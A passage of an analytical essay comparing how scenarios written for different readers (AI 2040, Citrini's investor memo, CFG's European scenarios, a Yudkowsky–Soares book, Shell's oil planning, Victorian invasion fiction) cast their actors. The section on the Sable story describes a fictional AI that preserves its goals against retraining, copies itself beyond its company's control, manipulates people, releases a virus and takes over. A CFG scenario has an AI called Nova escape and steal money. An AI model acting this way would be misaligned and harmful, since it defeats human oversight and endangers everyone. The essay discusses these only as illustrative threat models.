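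Alexander worries about how long the deal can last and, according to Hamamoto, compares it with arms control agreements. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades before they lapsed, but the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Plan A has to survive for more than ten years, through at least two presidential elections. In one of the team's games, a change of administration undid a slowdown.

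Semafor objected to the politics, writing that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders suddenly set aside personal interest and greed. This describes the plot well but is only partly an objection, since Plan A openly assumes the American part of this change. Kokotajlo also argues that the deal doesn't require much selflessness. A president might fear that a company head will use superintelligence to take over, the company head might fear the president, and every other country has reason to fear whoever wins. The plan first needs the agreement of the few people who might end up on top, and Kokotajlo admits that his argument is weakest for them.

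The economics drew sharper disbelief. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that there is any realistic scenario with 50 percent growth in a year "that isn't really science fantasy". The authors say they are uncertain about the numbers but confident that AI will transform the economy. If the boom were smaller, much of the case for slowing down would still hold, but the dividend would be harder to fund, and without it the plan provides no income for the many people it expects to lose their jobs.

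### What Kokotajlo would change

Kokotajlo's main regret is the order of events. In the scenario, nothing important happens until the United States makes a deal with China. He now wishes Plan A had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. He told 80,000 Hours that feedback from various people had persuaded him, and that the new order was more plausible and a better strategy. A government that has already restricted its own companies will look more serious in negotiations than one that is still racing while it talks about slowing down at a summit.

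Domestic rules would also bring benefits sooner. Kokotajlo estimates a 50% chance that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and the deal in the story comes in 2029. Plan A is therefore about as likely as not to start too late, by his estimate. Regulating first would let China catch up, but he thinks only slightly, because much of China's progress builds on American work and would slow down with it.

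This revision would change the cast. Congress, which passes one minor law in the story, could take the first serious step, and China's leaders would respond to an American decision already in force. The original gave legislators little to do even though they were among its intended readers, which is some evidence that it wasn't written to flatter them.

The group began to fill the gap in August 2026, when it published tentative proposals for domestic regulation, which Hamamoto summarises. One would require companies to reserve perhaps 70 percent of their computing power for customers. Another would let them automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading companies use around half their computing power for AI research, and that cutting the share to about 10 percent would slow the race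 significantly.

He is less certain about the ending, in which people hand more and more over to AIs and humanity begins to change. Many readers were "really freaked out" by it, he told 80,000 Hours. He partly wishes the authors had left it out, but he also thinks readers are right to be frightened and should decide what they want instead. One commenter on the legislation post called a handover to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and asked why the movement didn't push for Plan S.

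## Scenarios written for investors, European officials and the general public

An investment memo, a set of scenarios from a European think tank and a popular book cover much of the same technology as *AI 2040*, but for readers outside Washington. These works also have different authors, which weakens any comparison by audience. Still, some subjects appear in more than one of them, so we can check whether works for different audiences put different people in charge.

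### A memo from June 2028

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. James van Geelen, who runs the firm, wrote it with Alap Shah, an AI investor. Shah is a former analyst at the hedge fund Citadel, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. The piece is written as a memo to clients dated June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has lost 38 percent since October 2026. Citrini Research calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and uses it to explore whether it would be bad for the economy if AI worked as well as its backers hope.

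The trouble starts in the software industry. By 2026 a competent programmer with an AI coding tool can rebuild much of a commercial product in weeks, and corporate buyers use this to bargain for lower prices. One vendor expects to raise its price by 5 percent and settles for a 30 percent discount. Many software companies also charge per user, so a client that cuts 15 percent of its staff cancels 15 percent of its licences. ServiceNow, which sells tools for automating office work, responds to slower growth by cutting 15 percent of its own workforce and spending the savings on AI.

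In early 2027, AI agents take over much of people's shopping. They compare prices without getting bored, which ruins businesses that depend on customers' habits or impatience. DoorDash, the food delivery company, loses its customers' loyalty and faces dozens of new rivals. The agents also avoid card fees of 2 to 3 percent by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value.

Meanwhile, laid-off professionals take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver, and people like her push down wages for everyone already doing that work. The best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending, so a fairly small number of layoffs causes a recession by the second quarter of 2027. Citrini uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that shows up in the national accounts but doesn't circulate, because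 machines buy nothing for themselves.

Debt turns the recession into a financial crisis. Private equity firms had bought software companies with borrowed money, assuming that subscribers would keep renewing. Zendesk, which makes customer service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan in September 2027. Life insurers hold a lot of this debt, so the losses reach ordinary households' savings, and markets crash in November. By June 2028 house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11 percent in a year, and Citrini wonders whether even borrowers with excellent credit can keep paying their mortgages.

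### A crisis with no one in charge

In this scenario, thousands of companies cut staff because their rivals are doing so, and millions of people let software shop for them. Citrini describes each company's response as rational and the combined result as catastrophic. No single person makes a pivotal decision, and the heads of AI companies, who have large roles in *AI 2027*, hardly matter. OpenAI appears mainly when a procurement manager mentions it as a threat to get a discount.

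Workers mostly react to events, spending less and taking whatever jobs they can find. Officials are not much more effective. Insurance regulators in New York and Iowa make life insurers hold more capital against risky loans, which pushes the insurers to raise money or sell assets in a market that is already seizing up. The chair of the Federal Reserve holds an emergency meeting and describes the problem well. Two years into the layoffs, the government is only starting to consider proposals. bianet's *Citrini'nin 2028 senaryosu*, a Turkish summary of the memo, adds that the state is weak partly because income and payroll tax revenue falls just as more households need help.

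The memo is clearly written for investors. On its website, Citrini (2026) describes its purpose as explaining complex topics to investors, and promises subscribers that they will never have to ask "what's the trade?" Investors also appear in the story, but as a crowd that bids shares up while layoffs raise profits and sells when the bad news reaches the wider economy. An individual reader could not stop the crisis, only sell before it arrives, so for her the memo is close to an external scenario like Shell's.

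Citrini itself comes out best in the memo. The firm recalls warning clients in January 2027 that they were thinking about AI in the wrong way, and spotting early signs of stress among mortgage borrowers. A research firm that sells subscriptions has an obvious motive to give itself that part. The motive here concerns the firm's own standing with readers, since no reader gets to save the economy.

The advice is correspondingly modest. According to Askwho Casts AI, a podcast that recorded the memo, the text ends back in February 2026 and treats the crisis as a risk to model and prepare for. A member of an investors' forum quoted *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* as calling finding a new equilibrium "one of the few tasks left that only humans can do", but which humans should do it is unclear. Shah was more specific on Bloomberg TV. According to Kikar's *הדו"ח הוויראלי גרם טלטלה*, an Israeli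 news report, he suggested taxing AI companies' windfall profits to offset the harm to workers, which only a government could do.

### The Monday after

The memo came out on a Sunday. The next day the Dow Jones index fell by 821 points, according to the newsletter writer Linas in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. He reported that IBM lost nearly 13 percent, the investment firm KKR 9 percent and DoorDash 6.6 percent. TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Yapay Zeka'nın geleceği raporu, finans devlerinin hisselerini vurdu* adds that the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9 percent, and that it was IBM's worst day since 2000. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

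Citrini's memo only partly explains the losses. TRT Haber also mentions uncertainty about US trade policy. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* argues that investors had put so much money into AI shares that even a hypothetical risk made them take profits. The pattern of losses also suggests other causes. DoorDash is Citrini's "poster child" for a business that agents destroy, yet its shares fell only half as far as those of IBM, which the memo doesn't single out. Software shares had already been falling for weeks. Kikar reports that a large software fund was down about 24 percent for the year, and that hedge funds had made about $24 billion by betting against the sector.

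Even so, the response was faster and easier to measure than anything that followed *AI 2027*. Shareholders could act on Citrini's memo within a day, while nobody can say what Vance did differently after reading *AI 2027*. Shah said the reaction was bigger than expected. At least one member of the cast also replied. Andy Fang, a co-founder of DoorDash, said the ground was shifting under the industry's feet and that it had to adapt to AI-driven commerce.

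Fang's reply suggests how such a story could help cause the events it describes. In the memo, companies cut staff and buy AI because their shares have collapsed and their boards want answers. A scenario that makes real shares fall creates some of that pressure. One day's losses are far smaller than the 40 to 60 percent falls Citrini imagines, and there is no evidence that any board cut jobs because of the memo. But investors as a group can move prices by believing a story, which an individual reader of the memo cannot do.

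### Would the spiral keep going?

Economists mostly attacked the claim that the spiral has "no natural brake". Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, said the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). A senior White House economist dismissed the memo as "science fiction", and Noah Smith, an economics blogger, called it a scary bedtime story. These responses dismiss the memo without arguing against it, but an argument could start from the memo's own numbers.

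Citrini describes a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers have lost $30 million in pay. Half of that now goes to AI suppliers, who spend it on chips, electricity and construction. The other half becomes profit or lower prices. Total spending therefore falls only to the extent that the people who receive this money save more of it than the workers did. Wealthy shareholders probably would save more, so Citrini has identified a real effect. But lower prices leave customers with money for other things, and a central bank can cut interest rates to encourage borrowing. To get a collapse, Citrini has to assume that these offsetting effects are weak as well as slow.

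A shortage of computing power would also slow the replacement of workers. If every large company tried to replace its staff at once, the price of computing would rise until some employees were cheaper to keep. In the memo, AI gets cheaper every quarter, yet the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold all the turbines it can make until 2040, which implies that data centres are struggling to get electricity. More efficient AI models could explain both, but Citrini's scenario only works if efficiency improves faster than demand grows for several years in a row.

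The objection most relevant to the cast came from Claudia Sahm, an economist known for her work on recessions. According to Kikar, she said that such a scenario would lead to extensive government intervention rather than a spontaneous collapse. In effect, she is saying that Citrini leaves out a major actor's response. Shrinking tax revenue doesn't justify the omission well, because the interest rate on ten-year US government debt falls from 4.3 to 3.2 percent in the memo, so Washington could borrow cheaply. A better defence is that legislatures are slow. The whole crisis takes two years, and Congress could easily spend that long arguing over who should get the money.

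### Five futures for European policymakers

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), consists of five scenarios with two endings each. CFG says the scenarios should help policymakers test whether a policy would work in several different futures.

CFG describes its method in unusual detail. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its staff listed 25 developments that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another. They framed each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, whether the United States and China have launched rival national projects, and whether at least 20 countries have signed a binding safety agreement. Nine such questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The staff discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant,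 sorted the rest into about ten groups, and wrote a year-by-year story for each group. Experts from universities, civil society and government criticised the drafts, but CFG excluded anyone directly affiliated with industry. CFG considered giving probabilities but decided against it.

CFG's explanation of what it left out is direct evidence that its audience affected the content. CFG omitted a future in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy decisions. That is a reasonable way to choose training material for officials, but anyone who read the scenarios as a survey of what is likely would worry too much about open models.

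CFG also removed a public backlash from its selection, for a different reason. In this development, one of the original 25, more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to stop AI progress completely. CFG moved it to a secondary list because it would mainly make other developments, such as a treaty, more likely. It did the same with a global recession and the 2024 US presidential election, so this seems to be a judgement about causes rather than a favour to officials. The result still resembles *AI 2027*, in that citizens apply pressure and governments sign the treaty.

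The scenarios are alike partly because the two groups were in contact. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who commented on CFG's drafts, and CFG exchanged informal feedback with the *AI 2027* project. CFG also drew on a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and used *AI 2027*'s estimates of available computing power as an upper limit for its own. So although both groups describe a secretive American company racing a Chinese rival, these aren't two independent predictions. The differences between the scenarios are more informative, because the groups shared so much information.

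| Scenario | What separates the two endings | What European institutions do |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Whether one company's enormous training run succeeds | After a wave of cyberattacks, the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers |
| Big AI | How far Washington's limits on downloadable models reach | The EU requires publicly funded models to be open, or the Commission cracks down on American companies and they start to leave |
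| Diplomacy | Whether researchers learn to detect deception by AI systems | The Commission gives safety research 35 percent of the computing power in Europe's new AI data centres |
| Arms race | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it | The Commission's president hints publicly at a secret American project, and after a blockade the EU mediates |
| Take-off | Whether AI systems share human goals or only seem to | Europe leads an effort on biosecurity, but has no part in either ending |

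European institutions do far more here than in *AI 2027*, where European leaders hold summits that the Americans ignore, but they never determine the ending. In Plateau, Diplomacy and Take-off, the ending depends on a technical fact that nobody chooses. The US government makes the decisive choice in Big AI, and China's president makes it in Arms race. US presidents also have the most important meetings. In Diplomacy, the US president and his Chinese counterpart agree over a hotline, without the EU, to stop companies from releasing more capable models.

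Europe has the most influence in the ending of Arms race that CFG calls "Multipolar world". The United States and China pull back from nuclear war but can't trust each other's promises, so the EU and several neutral countries send auditors to their data centres. The EU then argues that it can't monitor what it doesn't understand, and wins the right to build its own advanced AI. A European official might well enjoy this ending, in which the EU starts out behind in AI and becomes one of three great powers. The first drafts of Arms race didn't include it and led only to war. CFG added a longer standoff after experts suggested that states might act with more restraint.

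Big AI comes closest to a lesson about what Europe should do. In one ending, the EU invests in open models and a European company becomes competitive, American lobbying in Brussels fails, and four of the five big American firms stay. In another, the Commission relies on fines and surprise audits without a strong European alternative, the firms pull out, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital services running. But the American restrictions also differ between the endings, and in the one that goes badly for Europe, Washington claims the right to enforce them abroad. An official therefore can't tell whether a better European policy would have been enough.

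The European Parliament and the courts have no role in any of the ten endings, which is odd for scenarios written in Brussels. Ordinary people do a little more. After an AI system called Nova escapes and steals about $140,000, millions of people choose to use as little AI as possible, and their concerns begin to influence European policy debates. This is one of the few times the public acts on its own in any of these works, though the movement doesn't determine the ending.

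### Sable

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote it for general readers and argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, it will kill everyone. The middle of the book is a story about how that could happen.

A fictional company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which has a long-term memory and doesn't reason in a human language. Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to attack famous unsolved problems in mathematics. During that run, Sable works out that further training could change what it wants and finds a way to keep its aims intact. After Galvanic puts it to work for customers, Sable copies itself to computers that the company doesn't control, acquires money, and gets people to do things for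 it. It later releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. In desperation, people give AI more and more computing power to look for treatments and to replace workers who are too ill. Sable uses that power to become superintelligent, and humanity dies as Sable remakes the planet for its own purposes.

Sable makes nearly all the choices that matter. Galvanic's staff decide to train and sell it, but they don't know what they have made. Governments and companies hand over the computing power without knowing who caused the epidemic. No president, minister or committee faces a choice like the vote in *AI 2027*, where people have the evidence and could still stop.

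Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason for this that doesn't depend on their readers. They think people lose control once a sufficiently capable AI exists, so the pivotal decision is whether to build one, and the story begins after Galvanic has decided to do so. They are confident about how the story ends but don't offer the plot as a forecast, much as someone playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. If the plot is only an illustration, its cast is weak evidence of who they think would matter in reality.

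The people who receive the advice do not appear in the story. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop developing more powerful AI worldwide. States would gather advanced chips in places where inspectors could watch them, and nobody could keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. States would also ban research that makes AI more efficient. If a country built a dangerous data centre anyway and refused to stop, the others should be ready to destroy the data centre as a last resort, even at the risk of war.

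The book gives citizens a more indirect role. It encourages them to contact their representatives, talk about the danger and protest lawfully, and its website collected pledges to march in Washington if 100,000 people signed up. It asks politicians to say openly that their country would join a treaty. Readers are thus meant to influence their leaders, who would then influence other leaders. Officials were probably also among the intended readers, since the publicity included endorsements from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre. But endorsements from retired officials also help sell a book to the public, so they don't prove that the public was a secondary audience.

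The Sable story works as a warning but does little to show how a reader could help. Nobody in it marches, and no government tries and fails to secure a treaty. *AI 2040* at least depicts the deal it recommends, so critics can ask where the deal would break down. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for their treaty outside the story, so readers have to imagine how a march in Washington could lead to inspections in China.

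### Readers or subject matter

The casts differ greatly across these works, but much of the difference comes from the plots and would exist whoever the readers were. A story about a financial crisis needs lenders and borrowers, who have little role in a story about an AI that escapes and conquers the world. Comparing Citrini's memo with the Sable story as wholes therefore shows almost nothing about how readers influence the cast. It is fairer to compare works where they describe the same kind of event.

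Mass unemployment is one such event. In *Take-off*, which CFG wrote for policymakers, governments around the world launch retraining programmes as soon as AI agents can do most desk jobs, even though many of the new jobs may soon disappear too. In *AI 2040*, also for policymakers, a government pays every adult a dividend. In Citrini's memo for investors, the government is still considering proposals when unemployment passes 10 percent, while insurers and private lenders get pages of coverage. This difference could arise because readers shape the cast, or because people who analyse credit markets for a living write about credit markets. Shah's call for a tax on windfall profits shows that he, at least, thinks a government could do something useful, so the government's inaction in the memo is a little less likely to reflect a settled view of who holds power.

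In stories of AI takeover, by contrast, differences in cast don't match differences in readership. The ending of Take-off that CFG calls "Loss of control" is for officials and the Sable story is for the public, yet the AIs decide the outcome in both. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo says is mainly for a broad public, gives the choice to a committee. These stories differ in whether their authors think people would catch a misaligned AI while they could still switch it off. Kokotajlo's team thinks people might, and wrote a branch in which they do.

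Scenarios about the race between the United States and China allow the closest comparison, because CFG and the *AI 2027* team read each other's work and agreed on much of the technology. CFG wrote for European readers, and European institutions fine, fund, mediate and complain throughout its scenarios. CFG's staff also work in Brussels and know those institutions well, so their background could also explain the European cast. But the Europeans do not control the outcome. CFG could have let a decision by the Commission separate a good ending from a bad one, but it made the endings depend on Washington, Beijing and the behaviour of machines.

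## Shell's scenarios for its own managers

CFG's European readers see their own institutions act, but the scenarios that planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell wrote for its executives in the early 1970s left the executives out. Pierre Wack, who led this work from 1971 to 1981, described it in two 1985 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*, *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* and its sequel, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) cites a US government report estimating that 85 percent of the scenario studies it surveyed drew on Shell's approach.

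### Separating the certain from the uncertain

From 1965 Shell planned with a computerised system that looked six years ahead and assumed "more of the same". An internal study looking ahead to the year 2000 concluded that the expansion could not last and that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers. In 1971 Shell cautiously tried scenarios while keeping the old system running.

The first set varied the obvious unknowns. One scenario continued existing trends. In the others, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take, the world economy grew half as fast, or coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Wack thought the set respectable, but Shell's top managers could do nothing with it. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on looking for oil, but they had geological theory and comparable sites to guide those decisions. The scenarios gave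 them several possible futures and no basis for judging between them.

Wack's team responded by looking for "predetermined elements", events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about it can predict that its effects will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that.

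To find such elements in the oil market, the planners studied what Wack calls "the characters on the stage", meaning the producing countries, the consuming countries and the oil companies. Iran would soon pump oil faster than it found it, so it would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil, but if it pumped the 20 million barrels a day that the companies would want by 1985, it would earn more than it could usefully spend. Oil left in the ground would then be a better investment than money in a bank. Indonesia could have spent far more money but lacked the oil reserves to earn it. No country had both enough oil to meet the expected demand and a reason to sell it that fast.

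Demand, meanwhile, was growing faster. Oil imports had long risen by about one million barrels a day each year, then by two million, and the team expected much larger increases in the mid-1970s. American gas production had levelled off, too few nuclear plants were running, and Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20 percent a year. Together, these facts made a shortage and a sharp price rise look predetermined. The planners were still unsure when they would come, how high prices would go and how governments would react.

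In September 1972 they presented six new scenarios. Three began with a break in supply in 1975, when the oil companies and producing countries were due to renegotiate their price agreement. These differed in whether private companies solved the problem, governments stepped in or nobody did. The other three spelled out what would have to be true for the shortage not to happen. The most optimistic needed three miracles:

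- Explorers would have to find enormous reserves in every oil province at once, although Shell's own staff gave each province only a 30 percent chance. If the chances were independent, even three provinces would all succeed less than 3 percent of the time.
- Producers would have to sell their oil as fast as customers wanted it.
- No war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity.

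Wack says that this second group won top management's attention because it "destroyed the ground many of them had chosen to stand on".

### Changing the managers' picture of the world

Over the following months, however, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He concluded that managers choose among actions that make sense within their own mental model of the world, which he called their microcosm. Companies have microcosms too. He noticed that Nippon Steel saw the steel market differently from the French steelmaker Usinor, and that each behaved rationally given what it saw. A manager who believes that oil demand will always grow will keep ordering tankers, no matter how many reports about shortages he reads.

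Wack therefore stopped judging scenarios by how good they would look in hindsight. He counted a scenario as a success only if it changed the decision-makers' microcosm, their mental model of the world. Otherwise it had no more effect than "water on a stone". By this standard, *AI 2027* succeeded with Vance only if reading it changed how he saw his options.

The 1973 scenarios had much the same content as the earlier ones, but the team rebuilt them around what managers had to decide. The supply shock became the expected course of events, which the planners compared to rapids that a canoeist can hear round the bend. Two "phantom" scenarios delayed the shock by five and 15 years, roughly the time Shell needed to bring a new plant into service and to pay it off, respectively. Managers could use these to work out how much they would regret preparing for a shock that came late. The planners also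 told each part of the company what to expect. Exploration and production would lose most of their concessions, while refining and transport would grow slowly.

*'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022) describes rougher methods of persuasion than Wack's articles, which make it look mainly like a matter of good design. After the first scenarios got a flat reception, Wack and his colleague Ted Newland deliberately frustrated senior executives for four or five days at a retreat in a French monastery, hoping that they would finally accept the scenarios' logic. Wilkinson and Kupers quote Newland as saying, "you are trying to manipulate people into being open-minded". Later heads of the team asked executives what worried them. One of these heads, Joseph Jaworski, spent his first six months on more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each.

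### Readers outside the story

Shell tailored the scenarios to its managers but gave them no role in the events, and no scenario branches on what they do. Producing countries restrict supply, consuming governments intervene or leave things to the market, and oil companies lose their concessions. The managers had to decide for themselves whether to build fewer refineries, and then check that decision against each scenario. Davis, explaining how Shell makes scenarios, describes those for business strategy as exploring "a world one does not control", which makes them external scenarios rather than strategic ones.

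The omission had a purpose. Wilkinson and Kupers write that the scenarios set a stage on which "readers imagine themselves as actors". Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) quotes Wack as saying that scenarios were most valuable for revealing options managers hadn't known they had. A story that included the manager's decision would have drawn attention to one option at the expense of others.

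Writers can tailor a scenario closely to powerful readers without making them characters. Shell's managers influenced which assumptions the planners attacked and how long the phantom delays lasted. The cast was still elite, consisting mainly of governments. In "Carter Miracle", a 1977 Shell scenario, President Jimmy Carter's moral leadership restores the world's confidence. Carter was not the intended reader, so he was presumably chosen because he was powerful or because the story needed a protagonist.

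The company itself was sometimes prominent in the scenarios. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2020) argues that Shell's scenarios repeatedly contrasted a harmonious world of markets with a chaotic one run by states, and presented the international oil company as a guardian of global stability. Managers could find this role flattering even if the scenarios included no managers.

### Whether the scenarios helped Shell

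Paltschik (2023) gives a typical retelling, in which Shell rose from seventh to second among the "seven sisters", the big Western oil companies, and to first in profitability by the time of the 1973 oil crisis. Any gains Shell made before the crisis can't have come from being ready for it. Shell also recommended scenario planning to the whole group only in 1973, and by Wack's account most of its decision centres had not acted on the scenarios of the previous autumn.

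The introduction to Wack's first article claims only that the scenarios prepared management for the shock, "if not the timing". They had put the break in supply in 1975, but the Arab embargo came in October 1973. They also underestimated the price. Oil reached only $6.15 a barrel in the highest scenario of January 1973, according to Jefferson's *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), and it went well beyond that when prices quadrupled after the embargo. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, recalls fifty years later that he had privately predicted $10 to $12 to David Barran, then chairman of Shell's British parent company, though the memory flatters him.

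Wack concedes that the embargo convinced any managers who still doubted. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the embargo, which every oil company could see. Shell may have reacted faster because its managers already shared a picture of what was happening, but showing this would require comparing its decisions with its rivals'. The article's introduction makes such a comparison for 1981. Other companies had stockpiled oil after the Iran-Iraq war broke out, while Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed, though one well-timed sale could also be luck.

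The best-documented link between the scenarios and a decision involves a failed investment. One of the 1971 scenarios gave coal and nuclear power a much larger share of the energy market. According to Jefferson, this thinking led Shell to buy half of General Atomic, a nuclear reactor business, in a costly 1973 deal. Shell later concluded that it could not build the reactor profitably, and its partner Gulf bought out Shell's share in 1981. Jimmy Davidson, who had headed group planning, recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues "resulted directly" in the investments in coal and nuclear. Turnbull gives a more successful example, saying that diversification helped Shell pay for the geophysical research that found the Brent oil field in 1971. But Shell had begun to diversify in 1967, after an earlier warning by Newland and before Wack joined the London team.

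Historians disagree about how much the scenarios mattered. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that scenario planning gained its legitimacy from the growing industry of "thought leaders", whose personal authority companies relied on when the future was unknowable. Fosbrook has also questioned whether Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operations. Turnbull applauds this scepticism but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence the company.

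The planner wrote those papers himself, and much of the other evidence also comes from insiders. Wilkinson is a former Shell scenario planner and Kupers a former Shell executive. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005) has three authors, two of whom were Shell economists, and *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001) relies on Wack's articles for the story. Andersson says that economic historians on Shell's payroll wrote the official company history, which helped turn the scenarios into "something of a global brand".

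The insiders do report failures. Wilkinson and Kupers say that the scenario operation nearly closed at least three times and that top management largely ignored its work in the 1980s. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) judge that Shell's later scenarios, though perhaps less farsighted than the early ones, had far deeper impact and more ownership among senior leaders. Shell also had to train people and redesign its planning system before the method became established.

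A study of one company over many years, such as Vecchiato's of Shell, can trace how scenarios change managers' beliefs and investments, but it cannot show what the company would have earned without them. There is fair evidence that Shell's executives heard about a coming oil shock and that some took it seriously, but little evidence that this made Shell richer than its rivals.

### Readers who can change the main event

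Shell's planners could leave their readers, the company's managers, out of the scenarios because Shell could not set the oil price. The governments of Iran and Saudi Arabia would decide how much oil to sell whatever those managers did. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic help decide how fast AI advances, and a US president may be able to restrain them. A forecast of superintelligence that left out their choices would omit some of the main causes. Shell's approach better suits people who must adapt to AI without steering it, such as hospital managers. An AI company could use it too, but only to explore what its rivals and governments might do.

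Some readers of Shell's scenarios, the governments of oil-importing countries, could influence part of what the scenarios described. The planners wanted them to save energy, which would weaken the producers' position. Barran warned the British prime minister, Edward Heath, in autumn 1971. In October 1973, Wack and others from group planning visited several governments with the crisis scenario from the Pink Book, a report of May that year. According to Turnbull, the report expanded the part of the scenario about consuming countries and set out ways to contain the crisis. Jefferson notes that it urged governments to attend to energy policy at once.

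The same planning department had finished a scenario book for managers only four months earlier. When governments joined the audience, their options got more space, as the hypothesis about readers predicts. But governments of oil-consuming countries had already intervened in one of the managers' scenarios, and the Pink Book gave advice as well as telling a story. Writing for governments therefore at most expanded a role they already had in the scenarios.

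The warnings had a mixed reception in London. In May 1973, a policy unit under Shell's former research director, Victor Rothschild, gave Heath's government scenarios with oil at up to $9 a barrel, well above any price in the January book for Shell's managers. The Department of Trade and Industry still expected prices to fall. In December, with the embargo under way, Davidson presented Shell's proposed remedies to senior officials, and he later recalled that the head of the civil service, William Armstrong, slept through most of the talk.

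## War stories written to move governments, from 1871 to 2015

Shell's planners could take their scenarios to a prime minister in person, but novelists and film-makers who wanted to change defence policy usually had to publish their stories and hope that ministers would read them or hear about them from voters. Melby, in the *Introduction* to a book on British invasion stories, argues that the genre developed alongside the idea that the public could influence military planning. A writer who believes this has good reason to fill a story with ordinary people, even when the story is meant to persuade the government.

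### The Battle of Dorking

George Tomkyns Chesney, a British army engineer, published *The Battle of Dorking* anonymously in *Blackwood's Magazine* in May 1871, just after Prussia and its allies had defeated France. Kirkwood (2012) recounts the plot in *The Impact of Fiction on Public Debate in Late Victorian Britain*. An old man who once served in the Volunteers, Britain's part-time soldiers, tells his grandchildren how Germany conquered the country fifty years earlier. A Liberal government had cut army spending, and much of the fleet was far away when the Germans won a brief naval battle and landed in Sussex. They broke the British line at Dorking, a railway junction in Surrey, and marched on London. Britain lost its empire and ended up paying taxes to Germany.

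The narrator fights but makes none of the decisions. The government makes the important mistakes before the war starts, and Chesney also blames the voters, as a nation "too selfish to defend its liberty". He freely described the story as propaganda for better defence. Morrison (2025) argues in *Staging the state of exception* that he had the narrower aim of getting readers to join the Volunteers. By that measure he failed, because recruitment stayed dismal.

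*Blackwood's* reprinted the May issue seven times, and a sixpenny booklet of Chesney's story sold 110,000 copies in June and July. William Gladstone, the Liberal prime minister, was cutting military spending at the time. He attacked the story in a speech at Whitby to working men, the same voters Chesney wanted to frighten. He complained that such "follies" made Britain ridiculous abroad, and warned that they led to "the spending of more and more of your money". The speech shows that Gladstone saw the story as a political threat, but not that the story changed anyone's vote.

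Members of Parliament referred to "The Battle of Dorking" for years. In August 1871 the Marquess of Hertford told the House of Lords that Prussia, Austria and France had each needed a lost battle before they took their armies seriously, and prayed that Britain would not need a battle of Dorking. Lord Charles Beresford brought up the story in 1877 to make a point about torpedoes.

William Harcourt, a Liberal MP, tried to end the scare by writing to *The Times* in 1872 that an invasion was impossible and that he feared a London cab more than a German soldier. In a lecture that May, he cited the number of ships that Britain and France had needed to carry their armies to the Crimea in 1854. An army engineer replied that the true number was less than a quarter of his. Chesney's brother Charles, a military historian, then corrected him on troop numbers, and Harcourt finally admitted he was ignorant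 of the subject. A story about a volunteer had led a politician and several officers to argue in public about troop transports.

An effect on policy is much harder to show. In September 1871 the army held manoeuvres with almost 33,000 men near the fictional battlefield. Kirkwood says the idea came from Chesney's story but gives no source, and Prussia's victory over France was reason enough to practise. By 1903 the government had also built 13 forts to protect London, three of them overlooking the site of the fictional battle. Kirkwood says nobody can trace the forts directly to the story. Chesney was an engineer who picked a plausible place to defend London, so other engineers could have picked it without reading him.

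Writing fiction may also have protected Chesney, who angered much of the government and still won promotion. Charles MacGregor, the head of British military intelligence in India, lost his job after he published a factual book in 1884 about the country's weak defences. Kirkwood thinks the fictional form helped Chesney, although MacGregor's post was also more exposed.

### The Invasion of 1910

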